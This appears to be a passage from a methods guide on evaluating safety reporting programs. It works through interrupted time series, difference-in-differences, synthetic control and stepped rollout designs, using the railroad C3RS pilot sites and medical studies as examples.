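A level change would make sense if the program immediately led to one important repair. A slope change is more likely if fixes accumulate over several years, as they probably do in most reporting programs. When the slope changes, the size of the effect depends on how long the program has been running. After *k* months the reduction is 1 − e^(b2 + b3·*k*), which in the last row is 20 percent at the start and 51 percent two years later.

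The slope term has to count months from the start of the program. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, originally multiplied D_t by *t* instead of (*t* − T0). This gives the same fitted lines, but b2 then measures the gap between them at month 0, long before the program existed. In the example, b2 would be +0.26, so a program that cut accidents by 20 percent on its first day would seem to have raised them by 30 percent. Their 2020 corrigendum gives the right formula. Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses*, point out that other researchers have sometimes misread the coefficient this way.

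Both groups used the example of Italy's ban on smoking in indoor public places, which began in January 2005. In Sicily, hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar events had been rising before the ban. Lopez Bernal and colleagues estimated that the ban lowered the admission rate by 11 percent compared with the projection from that earlier trend. Judging from the trend Wang and colleagues fitted, the average rate was about the same before and after the ban, so comparing the two averages would have missed the effect.

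### How long a series has to be

The Sicilian series covers 59 months, with 600 to 1,100 admissions a month. Accident series usually have much smaller monthly counts. Wagner and colleagues repeat a general recommendation of at least 12 points before the start and 12 after, which with monthly data is enough to look at seasonal patterns. They note that it is not based on a power calculation. Dividing 40 accidents among 120 months gives plenty of points, but the series still contains only 40 accidents.

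Allowing for a trend increases the number of accidents needed to detect a change. The level change is the gap between the two fitted lines at the start of the program, and a fitted line is less certain at its ends than in the middle. With equal periods before and after the start and a roughly steady rate, the variance of the estimate is about four times that of a comparison between two totals. Detecting a 30 percent fall then requires about 600 accidents before the program instead of 150. The projection of the earlier trend also becomes less certain the further it extends. If it is based on five years of data, its standard error is about 2.6 times as large five years after the start as it is at the start.

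Counts from earlier years help only if they follow the same trend as the years just before the program started. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise against including early years with a different trend, and recommend plotting the data first to check.

Seasons are another reason to use several years of data. A railroad that starts a program in April and compares the six months before with the six months after is comparing winter with summer. Using whole years on each side avoids most of this problem. The evaluator can also add to the model a term for each calendar month, or a pair of sine and cosine curves that rise and fall once a year. In the Sicilian data, adjusting for the season barely changed the result.

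Neighbouring months can resemble each other for other reasons, such as a staff shortage that lasts from one month into the next. This resemblance is called autocorrelation, and an analysis that ignores it will make the result look more certain than it is. If the correlation between one month and the next is 0.3 and fades steadily over longer gaps, an evaluator can estimate the average rate from 60 months only about as precisely as from 32 independent months.

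Ranney and colleagues checked for autocorrelation at two C3RS sites by testing whether long gaps between derailments tended to follow other long gaps. The correlations were 0.10 at Site 1 and −0.01 at Site 3, too small to matter much. Where autocorrelation is larger, evaluators can use one of several corrections, and it is best to choose one before seeing the results. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) applied six methods to 190 published series in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*.

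### Which date counts as the start

Any fall in accidents that comes from fixing reported problems can begin only after the first fixes are made. If a program has no effect in its first year and cuts accidents by 20 percent in its second, a model that assumes an immediate drop will estimate an average fall of only about 10 percent over the two years. Wagner and colleagues suggest leaving out the transition period, or modeling it as a separate segment if there are enough data. At C3RS Site 1, the evaluators counted the program's first six months as part of the "before" period because corrective actions had not yet begun.

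People may also react before the official date. In 1981, New Hampshire limited patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, to three paid prescriptions a month. The average in a group of heavy users jumped from about 5 prescriptions to 6.2 in the month before the limit, and Wagner and colleagues excluded that month to keep it from distorting the trend. Managers who expect a reporting program may fix hazards early, which would make part of the program's benefit look like a trend that began before it.

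These are good reasons to use a date other than the official one, but the evaluator should choose it from knowledge of the program, not from the accident record. If the true rate never changes over ten years of monthly counts, a test at a date fixed in advance has a 5 percent chance of finding a "significant" change. That chance rises to roughly 30 percent if the evaluator can choose any date in the middle 70 percent of the series and picks the one that shows the strongest change.

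Ranney and colleagues compared accident rates before and after three kinds of date: the start of C3RS, the start of corrective actions, and any date after which interviewees said they had seen safety improve. The third comparison is risky because interviewees may have noticed a run of good luck, and a test that uses the same accidents will then tend to confirm their impression.

### Site 2: damaged switches and heavy snow

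Sites 2 and 3 had no comparison data, so their results are based only on changes over time. At Site 2, the main concern was trains derailing on switches that an earlier train had run through and damaged. Interviewees said that crews used to try to repair such switches themselves without telling a manager, and sometimes did so incorrectly. With C3RS, they could report the damage without fear of discipline, and the railroad could repair the switch at once. A program could plausibly prevent derailments this way, even if crews run through switches as often as before.

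Ranney and colleagues divided the months into two groups. "High use" months were those in which employees sent C3RS at least one report of a run-through switch. "Low use" months were those in the nearly four years before the program, plus seven scattered months during it. Derailments caused by run-through switches averaged 0.80 a month in the low-use group and 0.56 in the high-use group, 30 percent lower.

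These averages correspond to only about 43 and 25 derailments. A simple comparison of the two gives a 95 percent confidence interval from a 57 percent fall to a 15 percent rise. The result became statistically significant (p = 0.02) when the evaluators adjusted for snow, which can cause derailments and was unusually heavy during the C3RS years. In the adjusted model, the coefficient for high use was −0.702, and e^−0.702 is about 0.50, so derailments were about 50 percent lower than expected for the amount of snow.

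Adjusting for snow was sensible, but the model did it in an odd way. It treated snowfall as a measure of exposure, like train-miles, and forced expected derailments to be proportional to it. Under that assumption, twice as much snow means twice as many derailments, and a month without snow should have almost none. (The evaluators added a small constant because zero has no logarithm.) But crews can run through switches in July as well. The difference between the 30 and 50 percent figures implies that the model expected about 40 percent more derailments in high-use months because of the snow. If derailments depend less strongly on snow, the estimate shrinks:

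| Effect of twice as much snow on derailments | Approximate reduction in high-use months |
|---|---|
| +100% (the evaluators' assumption) | 50% |
| +50% | 43% |
| +25% | 37% |
| None | 30% |

The evaluators could have estimated the effect of snow from the data instead of fixing it in advance. With so few derailments, the estimate would have been rough, but the confidence interval would have reflected the uncertainty about snow.

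The definition of high use is a more serious problem, because it depends on the events the program is supposed to affect. A month could count as high use only if someone reported a run-through switch. If a derailment makes crews nervous about reporting for a few weeks, months with derailments will tend to end up in the low-use group. Suppose the program had no effect, and derailments averaged 0.8 a month throughout. If the seven program months without a report contained ten derailments instead of the expected five or six, the high-use months would look about 20 percent safer. The definition could also make high-use months look less safe, since a month in which nobody runs through a switch has no reports and probably few of these derailments.

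Ranney and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements at Site 2 were significant only in comparisons of high and low use. They wanted to know what C3RS could achieve when people used it, which is reasonable. A measure of use that does not depend on switches, such as whether the review team met that month, would be better. To measure the effect of having the program, an evaluator should count every month after the start as a program month, including months when nobody used it.

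Two accounts publicizing the program did not mention snow or high-use months. NASA's *Inside The Rail*, a newsletter for railroads, described a 50 percent reduction in derailments from run-through switches at one site as the "end result" of the reports and corrective actions. Reilly (2017), in a presentation for the Federal Railroad Administration, listed the same figure under "Program Outcomes".

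### Site 3: a fall of 20 percent

At Site 3, derailments in the yards fell about 20 percent, from 3.2 a month in the four years before C3RS to 2.6 a month in the four and a half years after it began. The evaluators used a one-tailed test for a decrease and therefore halved the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. The p-value was 0.030, so the result was not statistically significant.

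Missing the threshold so narrowly matters little, because the evidence would have been almost the same with a p-value of 0.024. The averages correspond to about 160 derailments before and 140 after, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 36 percent fall to a 1 percent rise.

The possibility of an earlier trend matters more. The midpoints of the two periods are a little over four years apart, so a steady decline of 5 percent a year would produce the whole 20 percent fall even if the program had no effect. Ranney and colleagues looked for earlier trends by plotting the cumulative number of derailments. On such a plot, a constant rate gives a straight line, a sudden improvement a sharp bend, and a gradual decline a gentle curve, but the bend and the curve can be hard to tell apart by eye. A segmented model would test the difference, but with this number of derailments the interval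 around a 20 percent drop would run from about a 50 percent fall to a 25 percent rise.

Site 3 also had another safety program aimed at human error during at least part of the period, which could explain some of the improvement. The railroad said its traffic was steady but did not supply the number of cars moved, so the evaluators could not check. A 5 percent fall in traffic would account for a quarter of the improvement. The evaluators still thought C3RS had probably contributed, because the site had made some relevant fixes and derailments had also fallen at Sites 1 and 2. That seems possible, but the Site 3 series on its own is weak evidence for it.

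### When a pandemic arrives with the program

A projection assumes that nothing else disturbs the series around when the program starts. According to Multer and colleagues, the number of C3RS reports fell by 64 percent from 2019 to 2020. Trains ran less often during the pandemic, and many employees retired or temporarily lost their jobs, including people who knew how to analyse reports. The disruption was particularly bad for railroads that had joined around March 2020. By May 2024, reporting had still not returned to its 2018 peak, although more railroads were taking part.

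For a railroad that joined in March 2020, the level change b2 would combine the effects of C3RS and the pandemic. Accidents would probably have fallen because fewer trains were running, making the program look very effective. As traffic recovered, accidents would have risen, and the benefit would have seemed to fade. Dividing by train-miles removes this error only if the risk per train-mile stayed the same, which is doubtful because experienced staff were leaving and the remaining trains ran on emptier tracks.

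A shock just before the start can be equally misleading. Suppose a railroad has 100 accidents a year from 2016 to 2019 and 50 in 2020, and then starts a program that has no effect in January 2021. A straight line fitted to those five years falls by 10 accidents a year and predicts 40 in 2023. If traffic and accidents are back to normal by then, the railroad has 100, and the program seems to have made accidents two and a half times as common.

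If the shock and the program are far enough apart in time, the model can include both. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures* did this for chickenpox in the Chinese city of Shengzhou, where a second vaccine dose was added to the program in July 2014 and pandemic measures began in January 2020. Because the two dates were more than five years apart, the researchers could estimate a separate change in level and slope for each. They found an immediate drop after both.

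### A series that measures reporting

An interrupted time series can be well suited to testing whether reporting changed but provide very little evidence about whether safety improved. Adapa, Ivester and Shea (2022), in *The effect of a system-level tiered huddle system on reporting patient safety*, studied an American health system that introduced regular short meetings, called huddles, at three levels of the organisation, involving everyone from frontline staff to executives. The aim was to increase reporting, and the time series showed that reports of safety events, including near misses, rose.

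The number of reports is the right outcome for that aim, but it cannot show whether patients came to less harm. A longer series or a better correction for autocorrelation would only make the estimate of the change in reporting more precise. To estimate the change in harm, the researchers would need a second series based on an independent measure, such as monthly reviews of patient records.

### What happens when a program stops

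An unrelated event might explain a change in the counts when a program starts, but unrelated events are less likely to explain both that change and a reversal when the program ends. When New Hampshire limited the number of prescriptions patients could receive, the average fell suddenly. Six months after the limit began, patients were receiving an estimated 2.8 prescriptions a month, compared with 5.2 if there had been no limit. After eleven months, the state replaced the limit with a charge of one dollar per prescription. The average rose immediately to almost 4 and reached about 4.7 by the end of the series.

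Injuries at C3RS Site 2 followed a similar pattern. For a little over a year, the railroad stopped making the kinds of fixes that might prevent injuries, mainly because many members of the review team left at once and their replacements took time to learn the work. During that gap, injuries returned to about their old level. They averaged 7.6 a month while the railroad was making such fixes, which was 18 percent lower than the average of 9.3 a month during the gap and before the program. The difference was statistically significant.

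This is better evidence than the comparison of derailments at the same site, because turnover in the review team is unlikely to have depended on the number of injuries that month. But members of the team helped decide which fixes could have affected injuries, and so which months counted as high use. The analysis also did not adjust for snow or an earlier trend.

When a reporting program stops, accidents may not return to their old level even if it worked. Better lighting installed at a switch remains, and employees may keep some of their new habits. A return to the old rate is therefore evidence that the program worked, but the absence of a return is not good evidence that it failed. The reason for stopping can also affect accidents. If a railroad leaves the program because relations between managers and unions have broken down, that conflict could itself make work more dangerous.

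A restart gives the evaluator a third date to check. Belt Railway, for example, has announced that C3RS "is back", with a new review team and 24 reports by the end of the year. If accidents at such a railroad had fallen during the first program, risen after it stopped and fallen again after the restart, coincidence would be a much less convincing explanation. But if managers restarted the program because of a bad year, some of the second fall would be regression to the mean.

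## What does a comparison group add?

A single series cannot separate a program's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. A comparison group can help if those other changes affected it too. Evaluators of the Safer Patients Initiative, for example, subtracted the improvement at comparison hospitals from the improvement at program hospitals, a method called difference-in-differences.

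### From two changes to one estimate

Let A₀ and A₁ be the accident rates at a site before and after its program starts, and B₀ and B₁ the rates at a comparison site in the same two periods. The evaluator needs to know A₁*, the rate that the first site would have had without the program. The parallel trends assumption is that both sites would then have changed by the same amount:

A₁* − A₀ = B₁ − B₀

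This gives A₁* = A₀ + (B₁ − B₀), and therefore

effect = A₁ − A₁* = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

The imaginary rail yards North and South can serve as a test because the true effects are known. North's rate fell from 12 accidents per million train-miles in the year before its program to 8 in the year after. South had no program, and its rate in the second year was 11. Suppose it had been 14 the year before. South's rate then fell by 3, so we would expect North's to fall from 12 to 9 without the program. The estimated effect is therefore 8 − 9 = −1, which is the true effect. Comparing North with South in the second year alone gave −3, and comparing North with its own past gave −4.

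The two yards don't need to have the same accident rate, because the subtraction removes any constant difference between them. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that the method allows for selection bias as long as the bias is the same in both periods. The estimate is biased if the difference would have grown or shrunk even without the program. The method also assumes that the program had no effect before it started and never affected the comparison yard.

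Parallel trends can also mean that both rates would have changed by the same percentage. The estimate is then a ratio of ratios, (A₁ ÷ A₀) ÷ (B₁ ÷ B₀). For North, the two versions give different answers:

| Assumption | North's expected rate without the program | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both rates fall by the same amount | 9.0 | −1.0 (−11%) |
| Both rates fall by the same percentage | 9.4 | −1.4 (−15%) |

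Both assumptions can be true only if the yards start with the same rate or the comparison yard's rate does not change. More generally, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) prove in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that parallel trends holds on every scale essentially only if chance decided which sites got the program, if outcomes in both groups would have stayed the same over time without the program, or if the sites are a mixture of these two kinds.

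For accident rates, equal percentage changes usually seem more plausible. Better brakes might prevent a tenth of the accidents at every yard, which is more accidents at a dangerous yard than at a safe one. Assuming equal changes in amount can also lead to impossible predictions. If a comparison yard's rate falls from 10 to 5, the predicted rate for a yard that started at 4 is −1. Evaluators should choose the scale before seeing the results, and it helps to report the results on both scales.

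### Site 1: a 46 percent relative fall

C3RS Site 1 is the best case for the program. Ranney and colleagues compared it with another location on the same railroad, counting derailments caused by human factors per 100,000 cars moved:

| | Before corrective actions (3.5 years) | After (4.75 years) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% |
| Comparison site | 2.15 | 2.35 | +9% |

The ratio of ratios is (2.87 ÷ 4.85) ÷ (2.35 ÷ 2.15) = 0.54, so the rate at Site 1 was 46 percent lower than expected if both sites' rates had changed by the same proportion. Assuming instead that both would have changed by the same amount gives an expected rate of 5.05 and a reduction of 43 percent. The two results are similar because the comparison site's rate changed little.

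The evaluators did not calculate this ratio. They tested each site separately, found a significant fall at Site 1 and no significant change at the other, and treated the contrast as evidence for C3RS. This reasoning can mislead, so it is better to test the difference between sites directly. Suppose one yard goes from 100 derailments to 72 and another from 100 to 78, with the same traffic throughout. The first fall is statistically significant and the second is not, but the first yard did only 8 percent better than the second, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 40 percent better to 41 percent worse.

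Ranney and colleagues do not list the number of derailments, but the degrees of freedom of their tests imply 205 before and 137 after at Site 1, and 160 before and 196 after at the comparison site. These counts are enough for a rough calculation that the evaluation does not include. In the Poisson model, the variance of the logarithm of the ratio is

1/205 + 1/137 + 1/160 + 1/196 = 0.0235

The standard error is therefore 0.153, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.40 to 0.73, a fall of 27 to 60 percent. Random variation in the derailment counts cannot plausibly explain the result.

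The same counts imply that both sites moved about 17 percent fewer cars per year in the later period than in the earlier one. This supports the comparison because it suggests that the two sites faced similar business conditions. The evaluators were also right to divide by the number of cars moved, because lower traffic accounted for part of the 51 percent fall in derailments per year at Site 1.

### Other explanations for the fall at Site 1

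Site 1 started with more than twice the comparison site's derailment rate. Bad luck could not produce a gap that large with 205 derailments, so simple regression to the mean is unlikely to explain much of the fall. But Site 1 may have had a temporary problem, such as many inexperienced crews, that would have gone away without C3RS. Comparing the sites would not reveal this if the comparison site never had the problem.

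Another large safety program began at Site 1 about 21 months into C3RS. The railroad had suggested two comparison sites, and the evaluators rejected one because it had a competing safety program. They therefore seem to have compared a site that had C3RS and another program with a site that had neither. If so, the 46 percent is an estimate of the combined effect of the two programs.

The rejected site might have been the fairer comparison, and the evaluators could have reported results for both. Roth and colleagues describe how to use two imperfect comparison groups together. If the program's site would have changed without the program by an amount between the changes in the two groups, the program's effect lies between the two estimates.

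The evaluators could also have looked at the 15 months between the first corrective actions and the start of the other program. At the average later rates, Site 1 would have had about 36 derailments in that time and the comparison site about 52. Those counts would give a reasonable chance of detecting a 46 percent fall, which the other program could not have caused.

Data on derailments with other causes, such as broken rails, would have provided a further check. If those derailments had also fallen by 41 percent at Site 1, something other than C3RS would probably have been responsible. The data would also have shown whether managers had started attributing to equipment the kinds of derailments they used to attribute to people. But Site 1's management did not supply these data because it believed that C3RS could affect only human-factors derailments.

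The choice of date matters less. The evaluators counted the first six months of C3RS as "before". If derailments in those months occurred at the average earlier rate, counting the months as "after" would reduce the fall at Site 1 from 41 to about 36 percent.

### Why two sites are too few

The interval of 27 to 60 percent allows only for chance in the number of derailments. Accident rates at a yard also change for local reasons, such as the arrival of a new manager or the loss of a difficult customer. If these local changes have a typical size (a standard deviation) of 20 percent at each site, the evidence for an effect becomes much weaker:

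| Typical size of local changes | 95% interval for Site 1's relative change |
|---|---|
| None | 60% fall to 27% fall |
| 10% | 64% fall to 18% fall |
| 20% | 71% fall to 2% rise |

Data from two sites cannot show which row is right, because the difference between the sites combines the program's effect with the effects of local changes. More years of data would not separate these effects if the local changes are lasting. Roth and colleagues warn that standard methods can perform poorly when only a few units have the program, because those methods assume many units in both groups.

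The economists Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber developed a method for this situation that uses many comparison sites to estimate how much a site's outcomes usually change for local reasons. A simplified version ranks the sites by how much their outcomes changed. Suppose the program had no effect, and its site and 20 comparison sites were all equally likely to have the largest fall in derailments. The chance that the program's site would have the largest fall is then 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. With one comparison site, the chance is 1 in 2. Using both candidate comparison sites at Site 1's railroad would have lowered it only to 1 in 3. A large railroad has many yards, so future evaluators should ask for data from all of them.

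### Site 4: a fall that also happened elsewhere

At Site 4, the railroad provided derailment records for the whole region and separated the areas covered by C3RS from the rest.

| Derailments per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes, C3RS areas | 22 | 15 | −32% |
| All causes, rest of the region | 391 | 234 | −40% |
| Human factors, C3RS areas | 3.8 | 2.2 | −41% |
| Human factors, rest of the region | 103 | 62 | −39% |

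Derailments in the C3RS areas at Site 4 fell by a statistically significant 32 percent, but they fell even more in the rest of the region. If the C3RS areas had matched that larger percentage fall, they would have had about 13 derailments a year instead of 15. Without the regional data, Site 4 would have looked like another success, with a larger improvement than the 20 percent at Site 3.

Subtracting one group's change from the other's makes no sense here. Derailments fell by 157 a year in the rest of the region and by 7 a year in the C3RS areas, so subtraction would imply that the program caused 150 extra derailments a year in areas that had only 22 to begin with. When the groups differ this much in size, evaluators need to compare percentage changes or divide by exposure.

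The Site 4 data are too weak to support Ranney and colleagues' conclusion that C3RS had no impact on derailments there. With the counts implied by their tests, the ratio of ratios for all derailments is 1.14, with a 95 percent interval from 0.83 to 1.56. For human-factors derailments, of which there were only about 27 in the C3RS areas, the interval is 0.44 to 2.12, so the program could have halved or doubled them. The railroad also did not supply the number of cars moved. If traffic fell 12 percent more in the rest of the region than in the C3RS areas, that would account for the difference in total derailments between them.

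Other evidence makes a large benefit unlikely. Site 4 carried out few corrective actions, and employees there told the evaluators that the program had not affected derailments. So it would be fairer to conclude that the program had no detectable effect and probably did not have a large one.

No comparison data were available for Sites 2 and 3. A regional decline like the one around Site 4 could have produced the 30 percent fall at Site 2 or the 20 percent fall at Site 3, even if C3RS had no effect. Site 1 is therefore the only pilot site known to have improved more than a comparison group.

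### Railroads that choose to join

By 2024 many more railroads had joined C3RS, so in principle evaluators had more data. Federal Railroad Administration staff compared accident and incident rates per million train-miles at participating and other railroads. Multer and colleagues reported that the participants' rates were lower in some cases, but not consistently over time. They acknowledged that the comparison could not account for other differences, such as safety measures railroads had adopted independently of C3RS.

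When the pilot evaluation appeared in 2019, all eight participating railroads ran passenger trains, and no large freight railroad took part. A comparison of participants with other railroads is therefore partly a comparison of passenger and freight railroads, which do different work and have different kinds of accidents.

Membership also changed as some railroads joined and others withdrew, which can change the averages even if no railroad becomes safer. Suppose two participants have accident rates of 6 and 4, two other railroads have rates of 2 and 8, and all four run the same number of train-miles. Both groups average 5. If the railroad with a rate of 2 joins, the participants' average falls to 4 and the other group's rises to 8. The participants' average is now half the other group's, although no railroad's rate has changed. Evaluators can avoid this by following the same railroads throughout,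 including those that leave.

Difference-in-differences would remove any constant gap between passenger and freight railroads, but not differences in their trends, which self-selection can also cause. A railroad can join C3RS only if its managers, its unions and the Federal Railroad Administration reach an agreement. Railroads that reach one may already have improving labor relations, which could reduce accidents even without a reporting program and make the estimate too favourable. A railroad might also join because it expects accidents to increase, for example because many workers are about to retire, and a useful program could then look harmful.

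Adjusting for known differences between railroads, such as size or type of service, may help. But managers' commitment to safety is hard to measure, and it probably affects both the decision to join and the later accident rate. A better comparison group would be railroads that also wanted to join but had to wait, particularly if a lottery decided the order.

### When lessons spread to the comparison group

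A reporting program is supposed to spread its lessons, so spillover to railroads outside it is likely. NASA publishes C3RS reports without identifying details so that the wider railroad community can use them. Multer and colleagues describe a public newsletter, a searchable database and safety alerts. One railroad responded to C3RS reports by creating a course in which employees act out real incidents, and other railroads have since adopted it. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *About C3RS*, anyone who sends NASA a report is given confidentiality, but only eligible employees of participating railroads are protected from discipline. Railroads outside the program may therefore contribute reports and learn from them.

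C3RS also holds annual meetings for its participants. If one participant learns from another there, the benefit is part of the program's effect. The lesson biases the comparison only if it also reaches railroads that are supposed to be without the program.

Spillover from the program makes the estimated effect too small if it improves safety at the comparison site, and too large if it worsens safety there. If a railroad moved its best supervisors to the pilot yard, for example, accidents at the comparison yard might rise. The 9 percent rise at Site 1's comparison site was small enough to be due to chance, and it accounts for only 5 percentage points of the 46 percent estimate.

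Comparison sites on the same railroad share its rules, managers and business conditions, but they are the most likely to copy the program. Evaluators can check for this spillover by using both nearby and distant comparison sites. If the nearby sites improve after the program starts and the distant ones do not, spillover is a likely reason. The freight pilot that the Federal Railroad Administration described in 2026 may have had little spillover, because its review team fixed outdated terminology at its own terminal without proposing the same change elsewhere. Failing to share the fix is bad for safety, but it makes the other terminals a better comparison group.

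### Comparing whole series

Monthly or yearly data from both groups provide more information than two averages. A controlled interrupted time series fits a separate trend to each group before the program starts and allows its level and slope to change afterwards. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' changes.

*Sustainability of Ambulatory Safety Event Reporting Improvement After Intervention Discontinuation* (Clegg, West and Anderson, 2018) used this design in a group of American clinics. Staff at six clinics attended a one-hour session on safety events, received a one-page form for anonymous reports, and got monthly feedback for 15 months. The researchers matched each clinic with three others of the same specialty and similar size. Staff at the six clinics reported an average of 1.3 events per 10,000 patient visits before the intervention, 12.0 during it and 3.2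 over the 30 months after it ended. Reporting did not change significantly at the 18 comparison clinics.

The comparison clinics make it unlikely that a company-wide change caused the rise in reporting. The researchers picked clinics they thought would be willing to take part, and acknowledged that this could bias the results. It probably doesn't explain a ninefold rise that began immediately, but other clinics might respond less. Because the study measured reporting, it doesn't show whether patients became safer.

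With several periods of data, an evaluator can check whether the two groups were moving in parallel before the program. The usual way is an event study, which estimates the gap between the groups in each period relative to the last period before the start. Take these invented accident rates:

| Year | Program yard | Comparison yard | Gap | Gap relative to year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | +0.2 |
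| 2 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 2.3 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 4 (program starts) | 5.4 | 5.6 | −0.2 | −2.0 |

The gap was fairly stable before the program and then fell by 2.0, which is encouraging. But trends that were parallel in the past can diverge later. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from other economists. Boys and girls grow at about the same rate until age 13, when Jewish boys have their bar mitzvahs. Boys then grow faster, but the bar mitzvahs aren't the cause.

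The check can also miss trends that were not parallel. If C3RS had no effect at Site 1, derailments there would have had to fall by about 14 percent a year relative to the comparison site to produce the 46 percent difference. If the evaluators had looked for such a trend by comparing the first and second halves of the "before" period, they would have had only about a 23 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, so finding none would have been weak evidence that the trends were parallel. This problem seems to be common. Roth and colleagues cite simulations based on published economics papers. In those simulations, trends that the usual tests would miss half the time often produced a bias as large as the estimated effect.

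### How wrong could parallel trends be?

The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed a way to report results without assuming that trends are exactly parallel. The evaluator assumes that any departure from parallel trends after the program starts is no larger than some multiple of the largest one seen beforehand. In the table, the largest earlier departure is 0.5, so with a multiple of 1, the effect in year 4 is between −2.5 and −1.5. The range includes zero only if the multiple is at least 4. This calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the accident rates, which the full method includes.

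If the gap can drift by another 0.5 every year, the possible error after four years is 2.0. The benefits of a reporting program may take several years to build up, and by then the limits are wide. An early effect would be easier to establish but would probably be smaller.

Another version of the method starts from the trend in the gap. In *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026), setting the parameter M to zero assumes that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line, while a larger M allows it to bend. The paper recommends a larger M when a simple trend does not fit the earlier data well. A simple trend would often fit accident rates poorly, because they are erratic even when nothing has changed.

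### Building a better comparison site

Sometimes no single site resembles the one with the program, but a mixture of sites does. Synthetic control finds a weighted average of comparison sites that closely matches the program site's past record. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used it in 2010 to estimate the effect of California's tobacco control program. For a rail yard, it could work like this:

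| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (program starts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program yard | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Yard A | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Yard B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| ⅔ of A + ⅓ of B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The mixture matches the program yard exactly for three years and then predicts a rate of 7, so the estimated effect is −2. The standard method uses nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so it cannot match a yard whose rate is higher than every comparison yard's. Site 1 would have this problem if the railroad's other yards all had rates as low as the comparison site's.

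A close match over ten years is more convincing than one over three. When there are few accidents, the method may match random ups and downs that will not continue, so it suits frequent events or whole railroads better than a yard with 4 accidents a year.

### Sites that start at different times

Railroads joined C3RS in different years. The usual way to analyse them together is a two-way fixed-effects regression, which allows each site its own average level and each year its own shock, and estimates a single effect for the program. This works well if the effect is the same at every site and constant over time. It can give the wrong answer if the effect grows as fixes accumulate, which will probably happen in a reporting program.

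Suppose two yards would each have an accident rate of 10 every year without the program. At each yard, the program lowers the rate by 1 in its first year and by 4 in its second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early yard (starts in year 2) | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Late yard (starts in year 3) | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The program reduces accidents in every year that either yard has it, by 2 on average. But the two-way fixed-effects estimate is +0.5, so the program appears to increase accidents.

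This happens because the model averages two comparisons. From year 1 to year 2, the early yard's rate falls by 1 while the late yard's stays the same, which correctly gives −1. From year 2 to year 3, the late yard's rate falls by 1, but the model compares it with the early yard, whose rate falls by 3 as its program becomes more effective. That gives −1 − (−3) = +2. The average of −1 and +2 is +0.5.

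Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the model's estimate is always a weighted average of two-group comparisons like these. Economists call the second kind a "forbidden comparison" because it treats a site that already has the program as though it had none. If the program keeps improving safety at the early yard, this comparison makes the program look less effective.

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna offer a solution in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018). They estimate a separate effect for each group of sites that started together and for each later period, using only sites that do not yet have the program as comparisons. The evaluator then chooses how to average the results. In the example, this method gives the correct −1 for the early yard in year 2, but no estimate for year 3, because every yard has the program by then. With a third yard that never joins and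 stays at 10, the method also recovers the other two effects, −4 and −1.

In the experience of Roth and colleagues, the several similar methods now available usually give similar answers, so the choice of comparison sites probably matters more than the choice of method. Railroads that leave C3RS are harder to handle because most of the methods assume that a site keeps the program once it starts, and some of those that allow sites to leave assume that past participation has no lasting effect. A railroad that has left may still benefit from repairs it made while taking part, so it should not simply go back into the comparison group.

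## What is gained by staggering or randomising the start?

When railroads choose when to join a reporting program, their reasons for joining may also affect their accident rates. A lottery avoids this problem because the draw doesn't depend on a railroad's managers, unions or recent record. The lottery can decide which units get the program, or only the order in which they start. A plan in which every unit gets the program, but at different times, is called a stepped rollout, or a stepped wedge in medical research.

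### How a stepped rollout works

Suppose a railroad divides its yards into four groups and draws lots for the order. One group starts the program each year from year 2:

| Group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | without | with | with | with | with |
| B | without | without | with | with | with |
| C | without | without | without | with | with |
| D | without | without | without | without | with |

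Each group serves as a control for itself and for the others. An evaluator can compare a group's years with the program to its earlier years without it. In year 3, groups A and B have the program and C and D do not, so comparing them removes the effect of anything that changed at every yard that year. This comparison isn't possible in year 1, when no group has the program, or in year 5, when all of them do.

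Hussey and Hughes (2007), in *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, describe a plan of this kind for 24 health districts in Washington State. Patients with chlamydia or gonorrhea would receive drugs, or vouchers for them, to pass on to their sexual partners. Six districts would start every six months, in random order. The standard model for analysing such a study is

expected outcome = μ + α_i + β_j + θ·X_ij

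Here μ is the overall level, α_i is the lasting difference between unit *i* and the average unit, and β_j is the change shared by all units in period *j*. X_ij is 1 if unit *i* has the program in period *j* and 0 otherwise, so θ is the effect of the program.

Leaving out the period effect can be a serious mistake. Suppose the program does nothing, but the accident rate at every yard falls from 10 in year 1 to 9, 8, 7 and 6 in the following years. The group-years without the program average 9 and those with it average 7, because the program years come later, so the program seems to have cut accidents by 22 percent. Randomising the order does not prevent this error, since the program years come later in any order. Comparing groups within the same year gives the correct estimate of zero.

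Adjusting for time turned an apparent benefit into apparent harm in the trial mentioned earlier, which tested training for ten midwifery teams in a procedure that reduces the chance that labour has to be induced. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* reports that the odds ratio for performing the procedure was 1.11 before the adjustment and 0.78 after it. The 95 percent confidence interval also became more than twice as wide, because the effect of a program is hard to separate from the effect of time when more units have the program every month. In a review of 32 published stepped trials, only 17 clearly adjusted for time in their main estimate.

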